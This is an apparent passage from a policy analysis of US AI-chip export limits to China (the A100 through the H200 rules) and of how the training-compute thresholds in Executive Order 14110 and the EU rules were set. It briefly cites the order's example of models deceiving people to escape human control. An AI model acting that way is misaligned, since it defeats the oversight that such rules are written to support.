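| H100 | 16,000 | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Next generation (assumed) | 51,000 | 11 times | 10 times |
| The one after (assumed) | 164,000 | 34 times | 10 times |

On these assumptions, the fixed limit is at first more lenient than the policy Sullivan rejected, but it is stricter after one chip generation and far stricter after two. The US government can therefore tighten its policy every couple of years without changing the rule. The growth rate is illustrative, and the comparison ignores smuggling and chips made in China.

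The fixed limit also covers more products over time. Kendler's description of a rule that covers only the most advanced chips was accurate in October 2022, but it becomes less accurate each time an ordinary product reaches the A100's speed, as desktop workstations reached the old supercomputer limit in the early 1990s. Kendler said that BIS regularly reviews its controls, so it could change the limit. She also said that officials would consider foreign availability, meaning whether China could get an equivalent elsewhere, when they reviewed licence applications. Availability had helped to determine the limit itself in the 1990s, but in 2022 it became one consideration in individual cases, so BIS could keep the limit unchanged even if competitors caught up.

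### The opening left by two conditions

The August letter applied to future chips only if they matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed, and the October rule kept that structure. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by falling short on either one. Apart from the A100, the chips in this table are hypothetical:

| Chip | Transfer rate to other chips (GB/s) | TOPS × bit length | Needs a licence for China under 3A090? |
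|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes |
| A100 with some processing units disabled | 600 | 4,784 | No |
| A100 with a slower link | 599 | 4,992 | No |
| Chip as fast as the H100 with a slower link | 599 | 16,000 | No |

A chip can avoid the requirement by scoring below 4,800 on processing speed or by keeping its link speed below the limit. The second option becomes more useful with each generation because it leaves processing speed unlimited, whereas a chip using the first must stay below 4,800 however much technology improves.

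A slow link lowers utilisation, because chips that train a model together spend more time waiting for data from one another. Suppose the slower link halves the utilisation of the last chip in the table, from the 40% assumed earlier for the A100 to 20%. That chip still performs 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, against about 125 trillion for the A100. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 1,600 chip-years instead of 2,500. The unrestricted chip would outperform the restricted one by a wide margin, even with a penalty that is probably far too large for a link only slightly below 600 GB/s.

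BIS did rule out the easiest way to do this, which was to slow the link with a setting that the buyer might reverse. The entry covers chips that are "programmable to have" the higher transfer rate, so the reduction had to be permanent. BIS also added a separate control on items for Chinese supercomputers, which could apply to chips below the limit. But that control depended on the exporter knowing about the supercomputer, and it measured the machine by its 64-bit or 32-bit speed, which is a poor guide to AI training performance.

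Officials may have included a condition on links between chips because training a large model across thousands of processors requires chips that are fast and exchange data quickly. Kendler described the restricted chips in similar terms, as very fast and able to send information to other chips very rapidly. The condition also spared fast chips that mostly work alone, such as graphics cards for video games, which fits the stated aim of disrupting little trade. Kendler didn't give these reasons for the condition, but no better explanation is apparent.

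Requiring a licence for any chip that met either condition would have been too broad, because it would have covered all the chips inside network switches, which move enormous amounts of data but do almost no arithmetic. The simpler alternative was to drop the data-transfer condition and keep only the processing limit. This would have closed the loophole but also restricted some gaming cards.

Nvidia soon avoided the limit with the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but had a slower link. Fortune (2024) reported that companies like Nvidia had complied with the restrictions while still offering the same advanced capabilities. The government next used an Nvidia product as a benchmark in a letter in April 2025. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the letter required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia was selling in China, and for any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth,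 interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It again combined a named product with a general performance level, but a chip no longer had to match the product on two measures to be covered, and the letter did not use processing speed as a measure.

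## How did chipmakers respond, and how has the limit been redrawn?

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule by making two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in 2023. They match the AI computing speed of the A100 and H100 respectively, but Nvidia lowered the speed of their links to other processors to 400 GB/s. The rule required a licence only for chips that met the processing limit of 4,800 and also exchanged at least 600 GB/s with other chips, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in China without a licence.

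The US government has since changed its test three times. In October 2023 it removed the link-speed condition and began to account for chip size. In April 2025 it restricted chips with fast memory, and in January 2026 it opened a route for selling much faster chips to China. The table applies the 2022, 2023 and 2026 rules to eight chips, including some released after the rule being applied. The TPP figures come from the dense rates in Nvidia's and AMD's specifications.

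| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule? | Licence for China under the October 2023 rule? | January 2026 ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | up to 2,039 | Yes | Yes | Below |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | up to 2,039 | No | Yes | Below |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes | Below |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes | Below |
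| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No, but yes by letter since April 2025 | Below |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Below |
| MI325X (AMD) | 20,919 | 896 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Below |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | Above |

A chip that falls below the January 2026 ceilings still needs a licence, but officials may consider the application without presuming a refusal if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

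### How much did the slower link matter?

Nvidia went well below the 600 GB/s limit, perhaps because the 2022 rule, read literally, also counts a chip's ordinary connection to its server. With that connection included, the H800's total is about 528 GB/s, still under the limit.

The slower link did little to protect the American lead. It lowers the H800's utilisation, but utilisation would have to fall from the 40% assumed earlier to below 13% for the H800 to be as slow as the A100. Developers can also avoid some of the delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit. For most training work, then, Chinese companies could legally buy a better chip than the one on which the government had based its limit.

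The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) came to much the same conclusion. In its October 2023 rule, it said it had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 limit offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it did cover. This is the best available explanation for why BIS dropped the link-speed test, since it never gave one directly. In the same rule, BIS even told a commenter who had asked for a definition of the transfer rate that it was retaining this parameter, but the revised entry contains no transfer rate. The reply must be a mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft, because the A800 and H800 would have stayed exempt if the old condition were still in place.

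### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule, and several were about how to calculate a chip's performance. One commenter pointed out that the limit depended on counting "operations", a word the rule did not define and the industry used inconsistently. Another said that programmable chips have no built-in calculation speed because it depends on how the user configures them. BIS agreed that the count was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practical guide but decided to simplify the calculation instead, and worked out the TPP formula with an industry advisory committee. The new technical notes take the bit length from the numbers the chip multiplies, not from the result, which confirms that the A100 scores 4,992 rather than twice that.

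One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers that contain just one restricted chip. BIS refused because exporters could then have avoided the limit by shipping chips inside computers. It confirmed, however, that it had not meant to restrict telecommunications equipment such as routers and switches, which process a lot of data but are not computers as the control list uses the term.

The larger change was a second measure, performance density:

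performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The area used to calculate the density includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in advanced chips. It excludes memory and logic made with older, flat transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by packaging a fast die with a large, cheap die made with flat transistors.

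BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that are equally powerful together. If a manufacturer cut an A100, which has a die of 826 mm², into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 limit. The density would stay at 6.04, because speed and area shrink together. The rule therefore requires a licence for a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more. Cutting the A100 into four would avoid this requirement, since each quarter has a TPP of only 1,248. But a buyer would have to connect four times as many chips, and a run of 10^25 operations would take about 7,900 chip-years on chips just below 1,600.

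BIS did not explain how it arrived at 5.92. The A100 was probably the reference product for both limits, since 5.92 is 2% below its density and 4,800 is 4% below its TPP.

The revised entry has two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip going to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
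| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

The lower tier covers chips that BIS considered less powerful but that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. An exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment under a purchase order, and BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notice. If they raise no objection, the exporter can ship without a licence, though not to a military user. An official told reporters that this process was meant to be quicker than licensing for "gray-zone" chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*.

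Removing the link-speed condition was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because both chips have a TPP above 4,800, although officials said in the same briefing that the density measure would catch them. The density measure matters for smaller chips and for designs that combine several small dies in one package.

Without the link-speed condition, the limit would also have covered many graphics cards for video games. BIS therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and required only advance notice for such chips at or above 4,800. As a result, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 6.5 needs a licence, which officials will probably refuse, if the manufacturer sells it for data centres, while a chip with the same figures sold for gaming needs neither a licence nor advance notice. In 2022 officials had stressed that the limit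 depended only on technical parameters. The 2023 rule made it depend partly on marketing, although a buyer could still install thousands of gaming cards in a data centre. BIS asked for suggestions on how to draw this line more precisely.

The rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, because Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the government would update the controls at least once a year.

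### The H20 and chips built to the number

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 needs neither a licence nor a notice if its density is below 3.2. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to stay within these limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 limit.

Intel planned the same speed for two Chinese versions of its Gaudi 3 chip, 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits (TechNode, 2024). The original performs 1,835 trillion, so the Chinese versions would be 92% slower. They would keep the original's 128 GB of memory and 3,700 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

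The density limit also affected the H20's design. At the H20's TPP of 2,368, a chip needs more than 740 mm² of silicon to stay below a density of 3.2. The H20 uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with much of its computing capacity disabled, and has a density of about 2.9. An equally fast chip of half the size would have been cheaper to make, but its density would have been 5.8 and BIS would have required notice. The rule gave Nvidia a reason to use a full-sized die for a chip with 15% of the H100's computing speed.

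Nvidia could still improve everything that the rule did not measure. The H20 has the H100's full link speed of 900 GB/s and faster memory, at 4,000 GB/s against 3,350. It is a weak chip for training but a strong one for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. An H20 can read all of it about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so with a single user the H20 should generate text roughly a fifth faster. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each parameter it reads for all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic becomes more important.

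None of this counts toward the H20's TPP. BIS had chosen its parameters to restrict chips for training, and by that standard the rule worked. A training run of 10^25 operations would take more than 5,000 H20 chip-years, nearly seven times as many as on the H100. But a limit aimed at training does little to restrict a country's ability to run AI models for large numbers of users.

### The April 2025 letter

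By Nvidia's account, the letter of 9 April 2025 covered the H20 and any chip matching its bandwidth. The letter did not state how long the requirement would last, but five days later the government told Nvidia that it would last indefinitely. Fortune (2025) reported that the new controls also covered AMD's MI308.

Nvidia's description contains no numbers, but Intel gave some to its Chinese customers. According to The Sun Daily's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* (2025), which cites the Financial Times, Intel said a chip would need a licence if it reached any of these levels:

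- 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

The H20 and Intel's Gaudi chips far exceed these levels, as investingLive noted in its account of the same report. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the level Intel gave, so the two companies' accounts are hard to reconcile unless BIS worded its letters differently or Nvidia summarised its own loosely. If only chips with at least 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth needed a licence, Nvidia could have fitted the H20 with slightly slower memory and kept selling it. Under a limit of 1,400 GB/s, it would have had to use slower memory than any version of the A100, which dates from 2020.

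The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Chinese companies were probably already breaking the separate 2022 control on supercomputers. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the group said that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, and that the computer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably broke the control too. If this is right, H20s were useful for training in large enough numbers. It also suggests that a control that depends on knowing what the buyer will build was not working, which would explain why officials went back to restricting the chip itself.

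Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect. Because of the letter, it then took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed, according to its results for that quarter. Nvidia (2025) had first estimated the charge at $5.5 billion.

In July 2025, as part of a truce in its trade war with China, the Trump administration signalled that it might lift its restriction on H20 sales (Fortune, 2025). But Chinese officials discouraged the country's largest technology companies from using the H20, and in some cases banned it. In November, Nvidia said it had sold almost no data-centre chips to China in the previous quarter (Fortune, 2025).

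### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth.

Trump had named a product rather than a level of performance, so weaker chips were not automatically permitted along with it. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025) pointed out that the A100 and H100 were still restricted in theory, although both were older and less powerful than the H200. A list of permitted products leaves out older, weaker chips that nobody thought to mention, just as a list of banned products misses new ones.

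BIS solved this in January 2026 by turning the permission into numbers. The new rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security described these as chips "such as the NVIDIA H200 or AMD MI325X". The regulation itself contains only the numbers, which also cover the A100 and the H100. They fit the named chips as follows:

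| Chip | TPP as a share of 21,000 | Memory bandwidth as a share of 6,500 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 75% | 74% |
| MI325X | 99.6% | 92% |
| B200 | 171% | 123% |

AMD's MI325X is only 81 points below the TPP ceiling of 21,000, while the H200 could be a third faster and still qualify. So although the political decision was about the H200, AMD's chip determined how high the ceiling had to be. BIS may have wanted to treat the two American competitors alike, though this reason does not appear in the rule. Nvidia's newer B200 is well above both ceilings.

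In 2022 BIS set the limit slightly below its reference product, the A100, so that the A100 would need a licence. In 2026 it used the same method to define the best chip that China might be allowed to buy. It set the ceiling slightly above the new reference product, the MI325X, so that the MI325X could get a licence.

The policy behind the limit had also changed. In 2022 officials wanted as large a lead over China as possible. The stated aims of the 2026 rule are to maintain American technological superiority and to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which is much less demanding. The B200 has about 15 times the TPP of the H20 but only 2.3 times that of the H200. In practice, the rule returns to the policy of keeping a relative lead, which the government had said it was abandoning.

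### Conditions that make the new ceiling harder to exploit

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must first meet the specification limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added conditions on supply, customers and testing, and several of them make it hard to design a chip for the ceiling, as Nvidia did with the H20 for the 2023 limit.

The product must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot release a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and expect the same treatment. Exporters must also explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch.

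A company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, so it cannot export a chip that it makes only for China. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them.

An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves, though it may test only a sample. Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, exporters could classify a chip based on the manufacturer's claims alone. The laboratory also checks link speed and memory capacity, which the exporter must report even though the rule doesn't limit either.

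The buyer has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States before exporting it to China. This route allows for the laboratory test and lets the government charge a 25% duty when the chips arrive, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains.

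### Was it a mistake to allow the H200?

Members of the Trump administration who supported the sales, led by the White House adviser David Sacks, argued that access to American chips would weaken the incentive for Chinese companies such as Huawei to catch up. In Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called large exports "a significant strategic mistake" and said a lack of these chips was the one thing holding China back in AI.

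Chinese companies wanted the H200 because no domestic chip matched it for training, according to people in Nvidia's supply chain who spoke to Reuters. McGuire saw this as the reason to withhold the chip, while Sacks saw it as the reason to sell it, since a company that can buy the better chip has less need to invest in a worse one. Sacks's argument only works if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent on Nvidia, which it has so far been reluctant to do. McGuire's argument depends less on Beijing's cooperation, but it assumes that Chinese companies cannot get enough computing power by other means, such as smuggling chips or renting them abroad. In November 2026 BIS issued the Remote Access Rule to restrict such rentals.

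### H200 sales at the end of 2026

For months, American permission led to almost no deliveries. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Beijing wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States, where Washington could test them and collect a duty.

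In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Nvidia was still excluding data-centre processor sales to China from its forecast for the next quarter.

Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic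 World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

Many of the chips appear to be stuck in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion divided among that many chips would be $4,000 each, while a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on the unofficial Chinese market. Either Nvidia recorded most of these sales in another period or under another heading, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

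Even the smaller deliveries matter for training. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H200s would complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a month. In July, Chinese officials had told companies that they could receive limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritise Chinese processors for inference. That suggests Beijing also considers domestic chips a poorer substitute in training than in inference.

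Chips above the ceiling are still barred from China, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation (such as the B200) and its successor Rubin, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Some Blackwell chips probably get there anyway. Sellers in mainland China were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each, over three times the price of an H200 server. A recent analysis of leading Chinese open-weight models also found numerical patterns that suggest developers trained them on Blackwell hardware. The patterns can't show where that hardware was, since Chinese companies have also used chips in foreign data centres.

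Nvidia still sells chips to China that fall within the export limits and need no license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. That is almost 15 times the value of the licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in its latest quarter.

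## Where did the first training compute thresholds come from?

The training compute thresholds of 2023 came from research that began several years before the United States limited exports of the A100. Researchers first counted the operations in training runs to find out why AI was improving so fast, and later proposed regulating models by that count.

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Lennart Heim, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues repeated the estimate in 2022 with more models and found a doubling time of about six months. According to Sastry and colleagues, training compute grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by paying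 for more chips. This helps regulators, because a company can't set a new record for training compute without first buying or renting an enormous amount of hardware.

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang as one of the first to point out, also in 2018, what this meant for AI governance. Yonadav Shavit turned the idea into an enforcement scheme in a March 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights (the parameters) of the model they were training. Developers would keep a record of each large run, and inspectors would check that the weights saved on a sample of chips matched the record. Such a scheme needs a threshold, because inspectors have to know which runs developers must declare. It also needs a government that knows who owns the chips, so Shavit was already treating hardware and training totals as parts of one system.

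### GPT-4 as a reference product

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter used an existing product to set its limit, as the US government had done with the A100 chip in its August 2022 letter to Nvidia.

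The White House took a similar approach in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments. The commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples. The strongest of these, probably GPT-4 for text, therefore set the minimum level. In the same month Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry of large models. They wanted its threshold slightly above GPT-4's capabilities, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

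Setting a numerical threshold is much harder with a benchmark model than with a benchmark chip. Nvidia publishes the A100's speed, so officials could base a precise limit on it. "More powerful than GPT-4" has no such measure, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Pistillo and colleagues use an outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about as many as 5,300 A100s can perform in a year at 40% utilisation.

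### The first numbers

At a Senate hearing on 19 April 2023, Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, was asked about the pause letter. He doubted that anyone could broker an international pause that was "actually verifiable", Defense Daily reported. His written testimony for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), instead suggested that companies should have to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations", and trained models with more than 100 billion parameters.

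Matheny's threshold of 10^27 bit operations uses an unusual unit, which Matheny did not define. Pistillo and colleagues treat the figure as 10^27 ordinary operations. But if a bit operation means one operation multiplied by its bit length, the export rule's chip limit measures the same quantity per second. An A100 with a TPP of 4,992 performs 4,992 trillion bit operations per second at full speed. On that reading, Matheny's threshold equals about 6 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, three times the estimate for GPT-4. No other early proposal is so close to the export rule's method of calculation, and later ones dropped the bit length.

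The figure of 10^26 appeared in July 2023 in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They wanted to regulate models with abilities so dangerous that punishing the developer after the harm would be too late. A regulator would therefore have to know before training whether a planned model fell under the rules. Nobody had a rigorous way to predict dangerous abilities that early, so they considered substitutes, one of which was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than, "for example", 10^26 operations.

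Anderljung and colleagues gave four reasons for counting compute. The count is simple and objective, developers can work it out from their plans, and it correlates with a model's ability. It also correlates with a developer's wealth, since one who can afford 10^26 operations can afford to comply with regulations. They put the computing cost of such a run at nearly $100 million or more. They suggested the same figure as an exemption, so that academics and small companies below it would be certain the rules did not apply to them.

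But they made no definite recommendation, and saw two ways a fixed number could fail. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. They suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as new models did better on standard tests, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. A developer could also release a model trained just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it past the threshold. To address this, they suggested minimal rules on openly releasing models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold.

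The paper also discussed using models directly as benchmarks. Regulators would identify the most capable models they had shown to be safe, and regulate only models they expected to be more capable than those. The regulated group would shrink as regulators cleared stronger models. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would be hard to apply, because a new model might use less compute and less data than the safe one yet outperform it because of a better algorithm. To compare the two, a regulator would need details that developers keep secret.

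In September, Jeff Alstott (2023), a RAND scientist and former White House official, brought the number to Congress. His *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* proposed requiring developers to protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations from theft and submit them to an independent assessment. It described the figure as "several times larger than any AI system made before". It also proposed requiring owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips to report the clusters and check the identity of anyone running a very large computation.

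Pistillo and colleagues cite an October 2023 proposal that would have covered existing models as well as future ones. In it, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil called for a moratorium on models above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated total.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave legal force to three numbers:

- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, for any model
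- 10^23 operations, for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses
- 10^20 operations per second, for a computing cluster in a single data centre with networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s)

Companies above the first two thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights, and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

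The order targeted what it called dual-use foundation models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data, and perform well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and deceiving people to escape human control. A company cannot check a planned model against that definition, so the order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. The three numbers applied only until the Secretary did so.

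The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, one of 10^23 costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The argument that compute thresholds spare academics therefore does not hold for biology. The White House did not explain in the order why it chose 10^23. However, Alstott had warned a few weeks earlier that AI was lowering the barriers to biological attacks, and specialised models need far less compute than general ones. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of one model that appeared to exceed the biological threshold and none that exceeded 10^26.

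The word "primarily" is also hard to enforce. Pistillo and colleagues note that outsiders may be unable to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and that a model trained on mixed data might be dangerous too. On a literal reading, a developer could avoid the lower threshold by adding so much ordinary text that biological data no longer made up most of the training set.

### The cluster test and the 2022 chip rule

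The cluster test resembles the October 2022 chip rule, because both combine a theoretical peak speed with a connection speed. The details are quite different:

| | Chip rule, October 2022 | Cluster test, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to reach the level | One chip | All the linked machines in one data centre |
| Peak speed | 4,800 (TOPS × bit length) | 10^20 operations per second, whatever the bit length |
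| Connection | At least 600 GB/s to other chips | Over 100 Gbit/s (12.5 GB/s) between machines |
| Result | Licence needed to export to China | Owner reports the cluster |

The chip rule used connection speed to describe the product, while the cluster test used it to determine which machines count as a single computer. Without the speed requirement, an owner might have had to add up every server in a building, including those that never work together. The order also required the machines to be "transitively" connected, so two machines belong to the same cluster if data can pass between them through others.

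An owner could still have avoided the test by splitting a cluster between two data centres, or by using a network of exactly 100 Gbit/s. That network would have hurt training more than the A800's reduced link speed did, because it is much slower than the A800's link.

The order ignored bit length, so the number of chips needed to reach 10^20 depends on the precision at which the owner counts operations. It takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only 50,500 at 8 bits, so a cluster of 60,000 would exceed the threshold only if counted at 8 bits. A threshold set in TPP would have required the same number of chips at either precision. Even 50,500 chips is five times the number Alstott had proposed and 50 times Matheny's figure.

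The cluster threshold fits the model threshold well. At 40% utilisation, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second completes a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. The government would thus have learned about any cluster fast enough to train a reportable model in about a month, though a cluster too small to report could train the same model in a year.

The order also used the two numbers together in a provision on cloud computing, which told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. Until the department chose its own criteria, a run counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the test. The chip rule had also applied only when two conditions were met, until BIS dropped the one on connection speed less than two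 weeks before Biden signed the order.

### Why 10^26 in Washington and 10^25 in Brussels?

The White House did not explain in the order why it chose 10^26. The clearest account from people close to the debate comes from Sastry and colleagues, who wrote that the threshold was meant to capture future models. That matches Alstott's description and the view in *Frontier AI Regulation* that no broadly capable model yet appeared dangerous enough to regulate.

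European negotiators settled on 10^25 a few weeks later. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports suggesting that an earlier draft set the threshold above 10^26. The European Commission said in December 2023 that the final number captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

| Threshold | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated training compute | Would it cover GPT-4? |
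|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 0.5 | Yes |
| 10^26 (US order) | 4.8 | No |

So the EU set its threshold below the leading model to include it, as BIS had done with the A100, while the US set its threshold above the leading model to exclude it, as BIS later did with the MI325X. But BIS's chip limits are within 4% of their reference products, while the EU threshold is a factor of two below GPT-4 and the US threshold is a factor of five above it. Both thresholds are round powers of ten, and GPT-4's compute was only an estimate. Comparing the thresholds with GPT-4 shows whether the drafters wanted to cover existing models, but not why they chose those exact numbers.

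Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the US threshold was a little over a year ahead of GPT-4. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $69 million on H100s running at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, at $2 per chip-hour. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs brought this to about $104 million, compared with $10.4 million for the EU's threshold of 10^25. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run by then, but many had spent $10 million, including European ones. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

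### The 2024 reporting proposal

BIS also had to carry out the order's reporting requirements. It sent a mandatory survey to AI developers on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, and proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) that September.

Under the proposal, a company would notify BIS every quarter of any current training run above 10^26 operations or cluster above 10^20 operations per second, and of any it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

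BIS kept the order's general threshold but changed the cluster test. It raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting by splitting them between two sites. BIS did not explain why it chose the new speed. Networks linking AI servers commonly ran at 200 or 400 Gbit/s per connection, so the 300 Gbit/s limit may have been meant to exclude the older, slower generation.

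The meaning of the model threshold also changed slightly. The order had covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but BIS referred to a "training run" above that level. On a literal reading, a developer who trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each would have been above the order's threshold but below BIS's.

The stated purpose had also changed. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence, so BIS had to justify the reports as a study of the defence industry. It said that makers of military equipment would need advanced models to stay competitive, and that the government had to know whether those models were reliable and secure. The government might also use the reports to decide whether to stimulate the development of more such models. The danger that hostile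 states or terrorists would use the models came last in BIS's list of reasons.

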